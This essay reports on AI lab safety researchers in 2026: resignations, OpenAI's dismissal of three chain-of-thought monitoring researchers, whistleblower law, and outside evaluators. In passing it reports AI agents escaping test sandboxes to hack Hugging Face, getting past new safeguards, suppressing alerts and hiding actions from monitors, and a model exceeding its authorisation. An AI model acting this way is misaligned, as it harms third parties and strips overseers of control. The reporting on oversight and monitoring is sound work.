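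Several people who left in 2026 explained why. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February with a public letter warning that the world was "in peril" from AI and other crises at once. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in the company and in society. He didn't describe a particular decision, so readers couldn't tell what he thought Anthropic should have done differently.

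Jacob Coxon was blunter when he left Anthropic in September. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful.

Two senior people at Anthropic then publicly agreed with parts of his warning and stayed at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior employees were, the more they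 worried. He said that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and made clear that he was speaking for himself.

A drug company's head of safety who said anything comparable about its medicines would probably lose the job. Anthropic could tolerate these remarks more easily because it has long presented itself as the lab most concerned about AI safety. Its main argument for building dangerous technology is that somebody careful should get there first, which only works if the danger is real. Hubinger and Marks embarrassed the company without contradicting it. A manager who publicly opposed the release of a particular model, or said that a published safety report was wrong, would be a much harder test of how much criticism the company permits.

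David Robinson had led the writing of those safety reports at OpenAI, which publishes them with each major launch. He resigned in the autumn and published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he argued that OpenAI was rushing from launch to launch without enough care, because people who had succeeded through extreme confidence assumed they could fix problems as they arose. He wanted AI companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields. He also wanted much more capable systems to wait until new science could ensure that models would behave safely when nobody was watching.

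OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It also said it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. These measures are relevant, but Robinson's complaint was about the judgement of the people who decide when to use them.

One critic admitted that resigning from OpenAI had become "something of a cliché". Resigning shows that a critic is sincere, because he gives up a well-paid job to speak. But the public learns less from the tenth such resignation than from the first, and the company loses an employee who might have insisted on a franker safety report.

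### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had argued for preserving the ability to supervise AI models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. A person who reads it may catch a model planning to cheat. In 2025 the three had written a paper with staff from several leading labs, warning that companies could lose this ability if they built models that reasoned more but wrote less of it down.

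*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. Much of it concerns the researchers' contact with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, an outside safety group. In the summer Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies avoid these more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in 2024. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and sent him a version without company secrets.

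Korbak was dealing with Greenblatt for a different reason. In July OpenAI's AI agents had hacked into the software company Hugging Face, and OpenAI agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, investigate. Korbak became METR's main technical contact, and METR brought in Greenblatt to help it read the records. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president for research and safety, did not want outsiders to see the company's intellectual property. Korbak told colleagues that METR might not get enough access. He and Greenblatt messaged each other on OpenAI's system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

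On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks the company was looking for a leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 pm, and dismissed them. Greenblatt and the three researchers deny leaking anything to The Information.

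OpenAI first said it had fired the three safety researchers because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 9 October its research leaders gave a longer explanation in a note, which *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* (Financial Express) reproduces in full. They wrote that a thorough investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had admitted. They said that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", that spirited criticism was routine at OpenAI, and that the company forgave good-faith mistakes. OpenAI also maintained that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation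 group (KJZZ, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

On 8 October, the researchers published their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that they had stayed within their jobs and the company's norms at the time, and that their abrupt dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak. The table lists the reasons they say they heard, their answers and OpenAI's comments.

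| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | It had not approved Signal, but using it was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking | His managers knew what he was doing, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything | The same comment about Signal |
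| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by mistake within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |

OpenAI has mostly ruled out explanations without supplying one. If Wang's access wasn't the problem, what she did with it presumably was, but she says she told nobody what was in the email. If Signal was only one reason for dismissing Korbak and Balesni, the company has not disclosed the others. It did not publicly identify the information the three mishandled, who received it or which rule each broke. The three say they never got a written explanation either. They had also heard rumours about a memo shared with the board, but they say nobody at the company ever raised it with them.

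This silence has ordinary explanations. Employers seldom discuss dismissals in detail, and OpenAI could hardly describe a leaked design without leaking it again. But outsiders can't check the accusation without knowing what it is. The disappearing messages hurt both sides, since they might have cleared the researchers or supported the accusation.

In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed him because he had been warning for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni was less sure of the motive. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he said part of him hoped that it had been only a "badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". That would explain why the stated reasons were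 so inconsistent, even if no one at OpenAI was lying.

On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives sent Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, eleven sets of questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November. The dispute was still unresolved later that month, when the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, described the three as "ostensibly" fired for sharing information and left open whether OpenAI had been justified.

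### Where is the limit?

Opinions about AI in general seem to be safe. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the summer's "Pacing the Frontier" petition for slower AI development, and the company could hardly have dismissed them all. Wang was the first to use "pacing" in the petition's sense, but Altman endorsed the idea in September. After the dismissals, an OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. An employer would be unlikely to adopt an opinion a week after trying to suppress it, although it might want to silence people who kept pressing it to act on that opinion.

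Objecting to a particular product may be riskier. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her opposing a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in a case like this. An innocent employer would find it almost as hard to disprove, since anyone who objects often enough will probably have objected to something shortly before being dismissed.

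The evidence points more strongly to a limit on sharing information with outsiders. OpenAI gave that reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in 2024, and gave a similar one in 2026. Even if the company enforced such a rule fairly, safety researchers would break it more often than their colleagues because their job includes working with outside experts. An engineer who makes the chatbot faster has much less reason to talk to METR. So although several of the people OpenAI has dismissed over leaks worked on safety, that doesn't by itself show that the company was punishing critics.

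OpenAI questioned other employees in the same investigation, and comparing how it treated them would help settle whether it retaliated. If employees who had never campaigned about safety sent Greenblatt similar material or used disappearing messages and kept their jobs, retaliation would look much more likely. If OpenAI treated everyone who did these things alike, its own account would look more plausible. Only OpenAI has the records needed to make this comparison.

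The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says that the three violated "clear policies". The researchers say that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was still working out its policies. If they are right, OpenAI can't fairly claim that Korbak should have known what was allowed, but Korbak also can't be sure that he complied. The letter claims only that he made every effort to.

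An unclear rule can silence researchers who would have obeyed a clear one. Suppose a researcher would lose $2 million in unvested shares if she lost her job, and she thinks each conversation with an outside evaluator carries a 1 per cent chance of that happening. Each conversation then has an expected cost to her of $20,000. If the company told her in writing which subjects she could discuss, that cost would fall to almost nothing, even if the company allowed no new subjects. Korbak has said that former colleagues tell him they are afraid to talk to outside groups. He is an interested party, but their fear would make sense whichever account of the dismissals is true, because talking less to outsiders is safer either way.

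Anthropic has written down more of its rules. In October it gave METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees that they should share information with them, except for certain categories, including model architectures (the internal designs of models). A researcher at Anthropic therefore has a better idea of what she may say, but she couldn't tell METR about a new design that hid a model's reasoning, which is close to what the three at OpenAI were worried about.

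OpenAI took a different approach when it announced its own outside assessors in November. Staff on an approved list can talk to assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four groups involved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. But thezvi quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

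There is a case for these limits, since an employee may be mistaken or passing on gossip, and a company racing its competitors has secrets to protect. Apollo can also say publicly when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. But the employee who most needs to reach an assessor may be one management would never put on the list, and she would have to let her employer know she wanted to talk. Wang thought staff would be too afraid to tell the auditors what was really going on. By early December, Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) was reporting that Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about how much access Apollo had.

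### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, protects safety staff at companies that train the largest AI models. It covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their disclosures are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

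She can then report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to stop her. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. That is quicker than the State Department's Dissent Channel, but an update doesn't commit the company to any action.

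If the employee sues, she must first show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. In a dispute like the one at OpenAI, the company would therefore have to produce its evidence and could not just cite a breach of trust.

But the Act's list of people an employee can report to doesn't include METR or Redwood Research. A researcher who warns her manager about a dangerous model may be protected, but she probably isn't if she gives METR the same warning without the company's authorisation. The three researchers could point to the concerns they had raised inside OpenAI, but they would still have to show that these described a specific and substantial danger, which is difficult when the worry is that future models will be harder to monitor. The signatories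 of the 2024 letter had asked for a protected route to an independent expert organisation, which SB 53 does not provide.

Federal law was no further along by early November 2026, when the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act was still pending. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, had introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current staff, former employees and contractors who reported security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, as long as they reasonably believed what they reported. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop.

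Congress could also weaken the protection California has already given. According to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, accept independent evaluations or report incidents. Wiblin, who is campaigning for outsiders and staff to put more pressure on the labs, says the bill would undo most of the leading state AI laws, including California's. Even if SB 53's whistleblower clauses survived, employees would have fewer violations to report because their company would have fewer legal duties.

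A rival proposal would do less damage. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking another federal bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, which may improve the bill's chances from January.

Companies can promise their staff more than the law requires. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, for example, ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. But employees and outsiders need to see a company's policy to judge it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, found that only one of the seven companies it assessed, OpenAI, had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so after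 the press exposed its non-disparagement terms.

Publishing the policy did not prevent the dispute over the three researchers a year later. A whistleblowing policy is mainly for people who want to report wrongdoing, but Korbak needed to know how he could talk to METR during an investigation his employer had agreed to. After OpenAI dismissed him and his colleagues, they wrote a letter asking it to set out clear rules for such conversations.

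## Whether internal critics change what AI labs do

Even if an AI company tells its safety researchers what they may say, its managers still decide whether to act on what the researchers say. AI executives agree with their critics so readily that their agreement is weak evidence of influence. Decisions are better evidence, especially expensive ones such as halting a training run or withholding a finished model.

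The table lists eight decisions from 2026. Managers made all of them, and the employees who had raised concerns could only advise.

| Decision | What insiders had said | What else intervened | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards (February) | A safety team leader resigned that month but named no decision | Competition from other labs | Anthropic paused some training in August anyway |
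| OpenAI tests new models without extra monitoring (before July) | Two employees had warned executives by email | Release deadlines | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training (August) | Staff at major labs asked that summer for slower development | Its models had breached three organisations during tests | The pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Employees had warned about monitoring, and many wanted slower development | The Hugging Face attack | OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August |
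| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | The same warnings | An agent got past the new safeguards | OpenAI said it would resume once it had better ones |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Its researchers had raised security concerns | Two months of incidents and bad press | The model missed its planned October release |
| Anthropic gives METR staff employee-like access (October) | Jacob Coxon had resigned with a public warning | Public alarm about AI | METR can publish without approval |
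| OpenAI lets in four outside assessors (November) | Tomek Korbak had said METR needed more access | Anthropic's example and a White House accord | The first assessments are short pilots |

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees say nobody added any security measures. The New York Times saw the messages, and its report appears in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. Staff also asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and said managers dismissed their questions or acted too slowly.

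The emails described the problem well. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the models' usual safeguards to see how far they could get with hacking tasks, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the models also lacked systems that automatically review and block risky activity.

Better monitoring might not have been enough, though. OpenAI itself reported that the models had reached the open internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. The attack on Hugging Face came more than six weeks later. So someone at OpenAI saw part of the danger in time, but either did not recognise how serious it was or could not get the tests stopped. Sabin (2026) identifies several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*.

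According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, a German researcher outside OpenAI, later discovered an earlier incident. By 13 May, OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Experts who checked his evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, although no evidence showed that they had found one. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May incident.

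OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. California sued the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of the escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed escapes of their own.

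The emails are still the clearest case of an AI lab receiving a well-founded warning and carrying on. Reporters find cases like this by looking back from a disaster. OpenAI says it takes concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but nobody outside the company knows how many other warnings its executives received or acted on.

OpenAI handled narrower complaints better, though not graciously. When the security firm Hacktron showed in July that it could break into the company's systems, OpenAI's security chief called the effort "pretty sad". He later apologised, and the company paid Hacktron $6,500. Another group reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. The report stalled until one of the group's analysts contacted friends at OpenAI. The company then fixed the flaw and paid $500. An engineer can fix a bug like that without delaying a model, but the two employees'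 request could have held up a release.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it removed a promise to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

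The argument is serious, but following it would make a pause least likely when competition is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. The old promise had a weakness too, because the company that made it could delete it. Safety staff could quote it to their managers but could not use it to block decisions. It is hard to say whether Anthropic's safety researchers lost this dispute, since some may have agreed with the change.

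Under the new policy, Anthropic discloses more about the danger than it did before but promises less about what it will do. It now publishes risk reports and has asked METR to review parts of them. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied five passages cut from the public version, a draft of its internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

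### Pauses and a shelved model

Six months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. Its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. At the end of August, the company said it had halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. The suspension lasted several weeks.

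OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent got past the safeguards OpenAI had added since the attack and reached the internet. A review then found other unauthorised connections that nobody had noticed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again and said it would resume only when it was confident it had better safeguards.

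The company changed its practice in August, but the September escape shows that this had not yet solved the problem. Bonta's lawsuit also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. On the four-step scale of effect, the pauses reach the third step (changed practice), with little sign of the fourth (an improved outcome).

The attack probably did more than the warnings to bring about the first OpenAI pause. Employees had complained about monitoring for months while testing continued, but testing stopped within weeks of the attack. The warnings could still have helped, because a manager who suddenly wants to know what is wrong can act faster if someone has already worked it out. Every one of these pauses happened at a company that employed safety staff, so separating the two influences would require a similar incident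 at a lab without them.

The pauses may also have put each lab at less of a disadvantage than they would have in an ordinary month. Anthropic and OpenAI were both dealing with embarrassing incidents in August, so neither could use the other's pause to gain a large lead.

The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that insiders can influence AI labs. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. On 28 September the company said it would not release the model. DT Next attributes the decision to security concerns that OpenAI's own researchers raised before any known harm to the public.

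Other pressures pushed the same way. OpenAI had just paused training, and the press was reporting new escapes almost weekly. Few business customers would want a model that goes beyond its instructions, and OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun releasing at the start of the month. A harder test of internal critics' influence would be a model that customers wanted, that behaved well in ordinary use, and that worried only the safety researchers.

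### What came of "Pacing the Frontier"

Over the summer, staff at the major AI developers, including hundreds at OpenAI, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea in September, but only after a series of events that began outside the usual channels for dissent.

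Hindustan Times traces part of that series. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came out in late August. It shocked Jacob Coxon, then still at Anthropic, who resigned days later with his public warning. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day. On this evidence, an outside investigation and a well-publicised resignation moved the two executives to speak, although the letter had given them a word for what they wanted and shown them how many of their employees already agreed.

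Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman promised to match it. It was the only step a company could take alone, and it was also quite different from what the employees had asked for. Evaluators can tell the public how fast a lab is moving and whether it is being careless, but their reports may not slow it down.

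Ten days after the essay, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and METR published a summary of its tests of the model the same day. The launch was consistent with Amodei's position, since he had called for coordinated restraint, not for Anthropic to stop alone. But it shows that an endorsement commits a company to very little. OpenAI's pause later that month did slow development, though the company attributed it to the latest escape, not to the letter.

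### Who can stop a release

One group of critics at OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, can do more than comment. It is part of the board of the non-profit foundation that oversees the company. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until its concerns were addressed. In October 2025, when the company restructured with the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it agreed that the committee could order safety measures and halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would have allowed.

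Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He is a prominent alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and now advises the American government on technology. Raj (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm.

Christiano joined OpenAI's board as an open critic. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He said that by joining he was not endorsing the company's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour it could verify from outside.

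A critic who shares a veto is in a much better position than George Ball or the engineers at Morton Thiokol were. But a veto over releases does not cover everything that worried OpenAI's staff. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, and one of them had never been released. The committee's power to order safety measures might have helped if someone had told its members about the problem. The two employees wrote to executives. NASA's final decision-makers never heard about the O-rings, and a board committee that meets occasionally could miss an internal warning just as easily unless staff can contact it directly.

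Outsiders also can't easily judge how much the committee does. If managers expect it to block a model, they may withdraw the model themselves, and the public will see only a management decision. GPT-6.1 Astra could be an example, although DT Next credits the company's researchers and does not mention the committee. Christiano's own standard suggests that the committee could remedy this by publishing how many releases it has reviewed, delayed or made conditional.

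### Letting outsiders look

Until the summer, outside evaluators mostly saw what a lab chose to show them shortly before a launch. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw reasoning, but the company's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

Outside investigators got more access after the Hugging Face attack, though still not much. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators had two days on site at first and six in the end. METR later reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading 70,000 items at one a minute would take nearly 1,170 hours, and three people working eight-hour days for six days have 144. The investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement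 they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

OpenAI also ran a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack its system for monitoring agents. Both had escorts and used company computers that never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what the company had removed from it. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. If the patches work, the three-week review by two outsiders improved monitoring that employees had been complaining about for months.

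Anthropic went further in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without approval. Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model designs, but METR may say publicly what kind of information was removed and whether the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, which is slightly generous because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can dismiss its inspectors.

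METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

OpenAI's version followed in November. It had already published principles for outside assessors, which, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, included time to fix problems before publication. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four organisations, and thezvi quotes the terms for each:

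- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.
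- Transluce has six weeks to check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. The two intend to follow this with about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

This access falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees are most likely to argue about a launch, and none is assigned to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic's agreement, made a month earlier, suggests that a competing lab can already offer more.

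It is unclear how much credit OpenAI's internal critics deserve for the programme. Korbak had pressed for more access for METR. Mikita Balesni, who was dismissed with him, recalls watching outside auditors haggle over small improvements during his last week and asking colleagues why anyone was still negotiating after Altman's promise. He says nobody had a good answer. OpenAI also linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that it and five other technology companies signed in late September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A rival's example, that agreement and a lawsuit also pushed OpenAI towards such assessments, so it might well have done something similar without Korbak or Balesni.

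### Should critics work there at all?

People who worry about AI have long disagreed about whether to take jobs at the companies building it. Supporters say that insiders can see things hidden from outsiders, win over colleagues and have a plan ready when a crisis makes managers listen. Opponents reply that safety staff make a reckless company look responsible, that their research ends up improving the product and that they gradually come to accept what they joined to prevent.

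The events of 2026 partly support the claim about access. OpenAI's employees knew about the poor monitoring months before the public did, but they could not get it fixed, and outsiders found the probing of 13 May and the gaps in the monitoring system. Access seems most useful when the person who has it can also publish or stop something.

Some evidence also supports the claim about readiness. When OpenAI investigated the attack, its researchers read the reasoning the agents had written as they worked. Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang had spent more than a year arguing that companies should preserve this kind of record, and Korbak was there to help METR get access to the evidence. Influence on colleagues is harder to measure. Hundreds of signatures on a petition show that many employees wanted slower development, but they may have wanted it before any safety researcher spoke to them.

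Opponents can point to a clear case of safety work lending a company legitimacy. When California sued, OpenAI's spokesman cited the independent reports the company had published as part of the evidence that it took the problem seriously. But the same sort of work also gave its accusers evidence. METR's report helped persuade Coxon to resign, and Bonta's lawsuit quotes OpenAI's own research on how much harder models become to supervise as they improve. OpenAI's decision to let its safety staff publish that research suggests that it did not employ them only for appearances.

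Christiano's career illustrates the complaint about commercial use. During his first spell at OpenAI he helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. He worked on it as a step towards AI that does what people want, but it also made chatbots far more pleasant to use, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT with it. Goodfire's assessment similarly combines safety and commercial benefits, since debugging a training run can make a model both safer and better. Safety research can therefore help a company sell its products, but these examples don't establish whether AI would have advanced more slowly without it, because other people might have invented the same techniques soon afterwards.

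A year of decisions also cannot show whether insiders gradually give in. That would take a record of what particular people believed when they joined and what they objected to later, which most employees don't leave. But Christiano published his estimate of the danger and his opinion of the industry in the week he took his seat, so in a few years anyone will be able to compare them with what he says then and with the releases his committee has allowed.
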